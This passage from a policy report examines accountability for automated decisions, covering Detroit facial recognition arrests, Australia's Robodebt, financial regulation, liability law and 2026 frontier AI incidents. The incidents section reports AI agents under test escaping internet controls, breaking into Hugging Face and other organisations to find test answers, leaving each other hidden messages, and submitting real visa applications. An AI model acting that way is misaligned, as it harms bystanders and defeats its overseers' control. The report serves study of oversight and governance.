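Criticising one detective after an earlier false match did not fix the procedure. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false facial recognition match and photo line-up.

The city settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted new rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without independent evidence. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The settlement put the responsibility on the city, which could change the procedure. DataWorks Plus was not a party to the settlement, so it owed Williams nothing under it.

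### What operators can fairly answer for

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Vasquez was looking at a phone when her only job was to watch, and the detective went ahead despite a written warning. If operators never faced consequences, some would take less care.

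The substitution test helps separate the operator's share of the blame from the organisation's. Most people would become less attentive after hours of uneventful driving, and Uber should have planned for that. But many would still not have looked at their phones, so Vasquez bears some responsibility too. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who never opened a file would deserve more blame if they had half an hour for each flag than if they had three minutes.

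Civil courts can divide responsibility explicitly, so a jury can hold a manufacturer responsible without excusing the person using its product. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached down for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

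### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme often wrongly demanded that people repay welfare benefits, even though an ombudsman, an independent tribunal, a Senate committee and the courts could all scrutinise it. The scheme used simple automation, not AI. It began as a pilot in 2015, and the government stopped relying on its central method in November 2019.

That method was income averaging. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the person had to prove they had not under-reported their income, or repay the difference in benefits.

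Michigan's agency made a similar mistake by averaging quarterly wages, but Robodebt could average a whole year's income. If someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then truthfully reported no income while on benefits from January to June, they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits.

Before Robodebt, government staff contacted people, examined their files and could require information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces passages on how this changed. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, wanted most cases to proceed entirely online with little or no staff involvement. Welfare recipients had to explain discrepancies up to five years old, and anyone who did not could receive a debt and an automatic 10 per cent penalty. A whistleblower reported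 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. However, restoring staff did not fix the problem. When the online process failed, the department brought in many temporary workers to handle enquiries but kept using averaging. A caseworker following the department's instructions could correct a typing error but had no power to change an unlawful method.

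Officials had received clear warnings. In 2014, the department's analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging might not comply with the legislation. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015, which the committee approved, did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed".

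### Why the outside bodies did not stop it

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017 after widespread criticism. Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff that January and did not disclose the 2014 legal advice. They later obtained new advice from one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice, and it wrongly approved averaging as a last resort. When they handed over the 2014 advice in March, they falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since 2014.

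The Ombudsman also asked how many people's debts depended on averaging. Staff at Human Services prepared an answer of about 75 per cent, but their superiors replied that the information was not available (Mulgan, 2024, *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*). The department also helped the Ombudsman's staff draft the report, which was published in April 2017 with a letter from the head of Social Services vouching for the scheme's legality. Both departments then cited the report to defend Robodebt, so the investigation had made the scheme harder to challenge.

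The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn individual debts, had better information. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging was not enough evidence to establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the senior official in charge of appeals admitted to never reading the decision.

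Tribunal decisions did not set binding precedents, and the departments dealt with each loss separately, so one person could win and have their debt cancelled while everyone else's remained. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The department accepted its losses instead of appealing, which kept other recipients from learning that they had a strong case.

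Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published an article criticising the scheme in April 2018. The article added to doubts among staff at Social Services, who obtained advice from an outside law firm that August. The draft advice concluded that relying on averaging alone was unlawful. The department paid for the advice but never had the draft finalised.

A Senate committee repeatedly asked for the government's legal advice during an inquiry that began in 2019. Mulgan reports that ministers refused on public interest grounds, even when the committee offered to read the documents in private. The committee eventually recommended a royal commission, which would have stronger powers.

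The Ombudsman had another chance in early 2019, when his draft report included a section on the scheme's legality. Renée Leon, who by then headed Human Services, objected that the section could influence a pending court case and told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". He removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised the department that the person suing had good prospects of success, but Leon did not correct what she had told him.

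These bodies were all outside the departments, and each could ask questions or reach a judgement. But the Ombudsman and the Senate committee depended on officials for information, and the departments could comply with a tribunal ruling in one case while ignoring its reasoning in every other case. Anyone assessing such a body should find out whether it can compel documents and testimony, whether lying to it is punishable, and whether an agency must apply its rulings to similar cases.

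### How the scheme ended

Madeleine Masterton sued the government in the Federal Court in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt within days. Deanna Amato sued that June. In both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful.

The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court, concluded in September 2019 that raising debts solely by averaging income was unlawful. The government did not announce that it would stop doing so until 19 November, nearly two months later. Later that month, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful. According to Sadler's *ServicesAus’ tech systems made robodebt worse*, some debt recovery continued after the government had accepted that there was a legal problem, partly because of its IT systems.

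The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. In November 2020, on the day a class action was due to go to trial, it agreed to pay a further A$112 million in compensation, without admitting liability. That is less than A$300 for each person who received a refund.

After a change of government in 2022, the new ministers set up a Royal Commission, a temporary public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents. It reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", and that officials had been dishonest to hide its lack of a legal basis. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. The commission's evidence gave the class action's lawyers grounds to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which raised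 the compensation to several times its original amount.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies be legally required to help the Ombudsman, that significant tribunal decisions on welfare be published, and that a body audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations at least in principle, according to the Australian Government's *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. It rejected a further proposal to limit the secrecy of Cabinet documents, which might have let outsiders learn earlier what ministers had approved.

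### Who faced consequences for Robodebt

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that, after hundreds of complaints, an inspector found the decision flawed because the NACC's head had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025, and the NACC published its report in March 2026.

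The commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. It can force people to answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, which helps it find out what happened, but a criminal court cannot then use those answers against them.

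| Role in Robodebt | Person | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to write the proposal for Cabinet | Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Finding of serious corrupt conduct, no criminal referral |
| Approved the proposal's development | Scott Morrison, minister and later prime minister | No finding of corrupt conduct |
| Headed Human Services until September 2017 | Kathryn Campbell | Breaches of the public service code, no finding of corrupt conduct |
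| Dealt with the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | Finding of serious corrupt conduct, no criminal referral |
| Headed Human Services in 2019 | Renée Leon | Breaches of the public service code |

A separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission reported in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code 97 times. The inquiry could not fine or demote people who had already left. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary findings against former staff.

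The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. That is fair to a minister deceived by officials, but it also means ministers can gain from not hearing bad news. Monash Lens argues that ministers can escape responsibility by saying nobody advised them. Welfare recipients had no comparable protection. They had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began deducting money from their benefits, while the findings against Withnell and Wilson took more than eight years.

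Requiring a human decision has not solved the problem in Australian welfare. A 2022 law required a person to consider a recipient's circumstances before changing their payments under a different scheme. Michael West Media's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* reports that the Ombudsman later found two agencies had not taken adequate steps to ensure this.

### Naming a senior manager in advance

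Investigators spent years reconstructing who had known what about Robodebt. British financial regulators try to settle part of that question in advance. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 for banks, a firm must give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager, but they must show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

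An executive can be held responsible for failures in technology that another company supplied. In 2018, many customers of the British bank TSB lost access to their accounts when the bank moved their records to a new computer system. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier properly.

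In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). A bank may make too many automated decisions for staff to check each one, but it can still have an executive who must answer for the error rate.

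The following month, the Financial Stability Board consulted on 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). In October, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. This matters because managers can't be sure they have taken "reasonable steps" if nobody knows what those steps are for an AI system.

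If the benefits agency had a similar regime, its director might have to sign a statement accepting responsibility for the fraud model. After an audit found that 21 per cent of upheld flags were wrong, a regulator could ask what the director had done to find and reduce the errors. But a named manager can become a crumple zone too, if the organisation gives the title to someone who has no control over the budget, the flagging threshold or the decision to switch the model off. An outsider should check that the named person has those powers.

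### What liability law adds

Financial regulators punish managers on the public's behalf, while liability law lets the injured person seek compensation. In product liability, a claimant generally has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A new EU directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

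The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car could claim under it, but someone who lost only a benefit payment could not. It therefore excludes many of the harms that AI causes in public administration.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of these cases. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.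 Claimants still have to rely on national laws, which differ in how much evidence a claimant can demand from a company.

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest liability by arguing that they did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault.

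That last argument could create a moral crumple zone. An employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence at work, so it would gain little by blaming a careless reviewer. But a developer could claim that a customer's employee should have caught the error, and the court would then have to decide whether that employee had enough time, information and authority to do so.

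## Applying the same checks to developers of frontier AI models

A developer can blame a customer's employee for missing an error only after a customer has started to use its model. In 2026, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems while the companies or their contractors were still testing the models. In most cases, only the developer's own staff and contractors could have stopped them.

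Such a failure can harm people who have no connection with the developer. The benefits agency at least writes to a claimant when it stops her payment, but if a model under test enters a company's systems, the company finds out only if it detects the intrusion or somebody tells it.

### Internal oversight at an AI developer

Engineers who monitor test runs, executives who decide which models to release, and the safety committees on some boards all provide internal oversight, because they answer to the company. Trustees are harder to classify. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of its board. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trustees may not directly hold company stock, which gives them some distance from the company's profits. But the trust is part of the company's own structure, so a trustee who questions the board does not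 make the company answer to anyone outside it.

The 2026 incidents tested both this internal oversight and the companies' accountability to outside bodies.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-appointed group of 40 experts.

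OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Anthropic's September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studies AI safety.

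| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | Anthropic; the two organisations it first managed to reach had noticed nothing |
| How long did it take? | About eight weeks from the first signs in late May | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents, and seven for the fourth |
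| Whom did the company tell? | Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | For the first three, the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July |
| Who investigated? | OpenAI with outside security advisers, and METR with Redwood Research | Anthropic, and METR under a separate agreement |
| Who judged? | The EU's AI Office has asked questions but announced no finding | The same |
| What followed? | OpenAI paused some training and changed its rules for stopping tests | Anthropic tightened its monitoring and its requirements for test partners |

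### Who could have stopped OpenAI's test

OpenAI's staff had several chances to act before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were leaving each other messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

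The agents' activity caused an outage in early July. Staff took the affected service offline, repaired it and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it twice. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff had let the test continue.

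OpenAI therefore had human oversight in the ordinary sense. People were watching, they received an alert, and they could have stopped the run. But they lacked a clear rule for when to stop it and a reliable way to pass on what they had seen. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

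The substitution test suggests that the procedure was more at fault than the on-call staff. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop the test.

### How far the companies' accounts can be trusted

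Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed one incident, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR's outside investigation. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. This correction counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, but the public had only the first explanation for several weeks.

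Outside investigators depended on the companies for access. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators of the OpenAI incident agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it. METR and Redwood Research could study why the agents misbehaved, but OpenAI was left to review the decision on 27 June to let the test run. A forum would probably have examined that decision first.

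Anthropic's agreement with METR looks broader. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The first term lasts eight weeks and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

The UN panel was more independent of the companies, but it had no power to demand documents or testimony. It based its brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and other research. It gave governments options instead of recommendations and issued no binding judgement.

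### How other incidents came to light

The two companies told the affected organisations fairly quickly once they understood what had happened, but other disclosures were much slower. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

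OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A victim needs those findings early because it may have to change passwords or check for missing data before the investigation is finished.

In October Anthropic itself disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

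Another report came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which disclosed in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this. The public did not have to wait for Anthropic to find the problem or decide to reveal it.

### What state laws require developers to report

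California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline is 24 hours. The law also protects whistleblowers who warn of catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). San Francisco Public Press reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per event, down from $10 million in the original draft.

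None of this applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told Mission Local that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The law covers a limited set of incidents, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour outside a test. According to San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers had weakened a provision on reporting hacks to cover only those that caused physical harm. The earlier version might have covered an intrusion like this one.

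New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, as does a similar law in Illinois. But both laws define an incident essentially as California does, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met that definition. The shorter deadline makes no difference if a company has no duty to report a break-in.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, proposes requiring developers to report near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of the more serious cases and rules on what data developers must preserve. Those rules would let investigators check the original records months later instead of relying on the company's summary.

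### What the EU's AI Office can do

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), published by the European Parliament's research service. The act lets the Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

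The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after officials judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. This is the closest any of these cases has come to public accountability, because a forum that can impose penalties refused to accept the first account it received.

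It is less certain whether the rules apply. Developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. As Fischer and Presta explain, the definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, so it arguably excludes the Hugging Face intrusion. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. The model that did most of the damage was also an internal prototype, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover it.

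OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. The AI Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. If the office decides that OpenAI had to report it and imposes a penalty, other developers will learn where the threshold for reporting lies. Until then, each company has to interpret the law for itself.

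### What US federal agencies have done

No federal law clearly requires American developers to report these incidents. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in October 2026, announced that developers must disclose them immediately. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Hoefer also describes voluntary incident-response practices that three federal agencies published that month.

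The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can use subpoenas to compel companies to answer questions, which neither METR nor the UN panel could do. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

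The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can ask whether a company misled its customers about safety. Whether staff should have stopped a test on 27 June is a different question. A case based on promises to consumers might leave out the conduct that mattered most to Hugging Face, which was harmed as a bystander.

### Outside evaluators with an employee's access

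In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to permanently giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These evaluators could see problems before a release and talk to the staff involved, instead of reconstructing events from selected documents months later.

Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the plan lacks three things that make bank supervision work. A bank does not choose whether to keep paying its supervisor. The supervisor follows a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. At the end of those steps, it can act, for example by freezing a product. An evaluator who works on site but has none of these powers is closer to an auditor.

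The table compares the outside mechanisms with the elements of accountability.

| Mechanism | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A forum, a duty to report and possible fines | A duty to report most break-ins, and an independent investigation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar duty with a shorter deadline | A broader definition of an incident |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | A forum that can question, judge and penalise | A clear reporting threshold, and certainty about unreleased models |
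| FTC subpoenas | Compulsory questions and possible legal action | A regular duty to report, and a focus on harm to third parties |
| Evaluators with employee-level access | Well-informed questions and possibly a published judgement | A legal obligation to answer, and power to impose consequences |

### A proposal for an outside supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures. The first is to attach a named person to every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, the developer would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed. It would add the outcome later. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary.

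The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which incidents the company treated as minor. For 27 June, it would have shown who let OpenAI's test continue and whether anyone disagreed. But the staff involved apparently saw a routine alert, and people rarely keep careful records of decisions that seem unimportant. A named decision-maker could also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. To prevent this, the proposal calls for judging how the person decided, so someone who weighed the evidence and answered objections could defend a decision that turned out badly.

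The second measure is a team inside each laboratory that can halt certain actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside their test environment

All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for these teams, and the person with the power to stop an action would not report to the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. They concede that the power to stop an action is not enough if nobody uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

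The third measure is to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer builds a new model every 90 days, and one team needs 120 days to review each. The team finishes reviewing the first model 120 days after that model is ready, but the delay grows to 150 days for the second and 180 for the third. By the time the third review ends, the developer has built two more models using findings that nobody had finished checking. The developer would therefore also commit in advance to what reviewers must complete before the next step can begin.

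Neither number proves that a model is safe, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. Companies could also start counting building time late or define the review narrowly, so the supervisor would time both.

Laboratories could publish their decision-makers and the two times now, without anyone's permission. Publishing them would be disclosure, but not yet accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and expect that the power to stop a laboratory would first require a contract and eventually a law. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records. Their proposal also assumes that technical monitoring works. For example, an outside supervisor could not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July without first hearing about them.

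### Whether voluntary measures are enough

Developers can point out that they volunteered much of what the public knows about these incidents. Anthropic told organisations about intrusions they had not detected, and published a transcript that outsiders could use to challenge its explanation. In September, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits.

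Penalties could plausibly make this candour rarer. Anthropic said it had followed a "blameless postmortem" culture, in which staff look for causes without punishing individuals. A company that searches 481 million transcripts may create evidence against itself, and if each discovery led to a fine, it might search less. To address this, GovAI recommends trials of a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. It combines this with compulsory reporting, so a company could not stay silent.

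Critics reply that voluntary accounts let a company choose how to describe its own failure. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to treating the Hugging Face incident mainly as a problem with the model. They argue that OpenAI's system behaved as its developers had built it to, by pursuing a fixed goal after the developers had removed the legitimate ways to reach it. In their view, talk of misalignment therefore shifts blame from the company to the software and makes ordinary liability look inadequate.

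The panel's brief discusses liability but warns that courts would face hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to cover. Fischer and Presta add that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target. A negligence claim would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care, and would not require proof of that intent. The unheeded alert and the missing monitoring would both be relevant evidence.

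The two explanations are compatible. The agents behaved in ways that OpenAI did not want, and OpenAI tested them without safeguards it already had. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), although it considers the effects of training a graver concern. Better training might make the next model behave, but it would not explain why people who saw the warnings let the test go on.

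In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) calls for an inquiry into the systemic failures behind these incidents, with the aim of regulation. A congressional committee could subpoena the on-call staff's messages from June and question the executives who approved the restart in July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled those warnings, and can decide how much of the review to publish.

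## Deciding whether to approve a system, and on what evidence

OpenAI did not need anyone else's permission to restart its tests in July 2026, but a public agency may need a city council or parliament to vote before it can use a system. The council or parliament members have to decide whether the system should have that role and which safeguards they can count on. If the benefits agency promises that a caseworker will review every flag, the members need to know how many wrong flags caseworkers catch.

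### Green's two-stage proposal

Green found that laws rely on human oversight without evidence that it works, and proposed institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify an algorithm publicly and win approval before using it for decisions above a certain level of seriousness. Policymakers would assume that human oversight is ineffective unless the agency proved otherwise.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that answers two questions. One is whether to use the algorithm in the decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, cross a "red line" because they would remain unjust even if the software became more accurate. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs discretion if an official has to weigh conflicting aims given one person's circumstances. An algorithm is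 trustworthy if rigorous tests on the actual task, stricter when the stakes are higher, show that it is accurate and fair, and if outsiders can examine its code, data and development.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
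| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, entirely or for the most part | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Staff at the benefits agency need little discretion to establish whether a claimant had a job in March, because a payslip can settle it. To decide whether she hid the job deliberately, they have to consider her circumstances. An algorithm could therefore help with the first question even if the agency left the second entirely to people.

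The report must also explain how staff and the algorithm will work together. Developers would first test the two together with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency could go ahead only if the tests suggested that the algorithm improved people's decisions and that people could oversee it. The agency would also need a plan to monitor how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. None of the policies in Green's survey required anyone to test people and an algorithm together before use.

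In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to describe a surveillance technology's proposed use, effects and governance. The council discusses the report in an open meeting before it votes. The model for state and federal agencies is the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them. This is a weaker check because the agency makes the final decision itself, though a court may review it.

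### Approval as accountability

For Bovens, accountability is mainly retrospective, because an actor explains what it has already done. A council that votes on the fraud model is an outside forum that can question the agency, judge the proposal and refuse it. But the agency has not yet stopped anybody's payment, so it has little to account for beyond its choice of model and its tests. Speaking at the meeting counts as participation, because residents are helping to make a decision.

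The difference matters later, because a council that approved the model shares responsibility for it and may be reluctant to criticise it. The best reply to this concern is that the written justification, like a published impact assessment, contains predictions that the council can later compare with results. The council can do this only if the approval requires the agency to report those results.

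### What happened in Cambridge

Several American cities have laws like the one in Cambridge. The American Civil Liberties Union's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) requires a council's approval before a city funds, acquires or uses surveillance technology, or puts it to a new purpose. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, most such laws require an impact report and a use policy, and many also require annual reports. An early review that the law firm Hogan Lovells helped to produce counted at least 15 places with these laws. It found more transparency in places where the laws had succeeded, but said it was too soon to judge the effect in many others.

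In February 2025 Cambridge's council voted 6–3 to approve cameras from Flock Safety that read vehicle number plates. By September, councillors feared the federal government might obtain the data, and asked the city manager to reconsider before anyone installed the cameras. He told them the city was "learning a lot very quickly" about how federal agencies dealt with vendors, Cambridge Day reported.

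The city installed the cameras anyway. Cambridge Day's *Cambridge wants surveillance tech paused until company addresses fears* (2025) reports that councillors then voted unanimously to turn them off until another vote. Officials switched off 16 cameras, according to The Record's *Cities reverse course on automated license plate reader cameras amid privacy concerns*. Flock still put up two more, and the police commissioner said the city discovered them only on the day of a December committee meeting. The company blamed a "preexisting work order", and Cambridge ended the contract, Cambridge Day (2025) reported.

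The February vote did not protect residents from a risk that councillors came to see as serious only months later. But the council could still change its mind, and did so within eight months. The two extra cameras show why somebody has to check whether a supplier obeys an order to stop.

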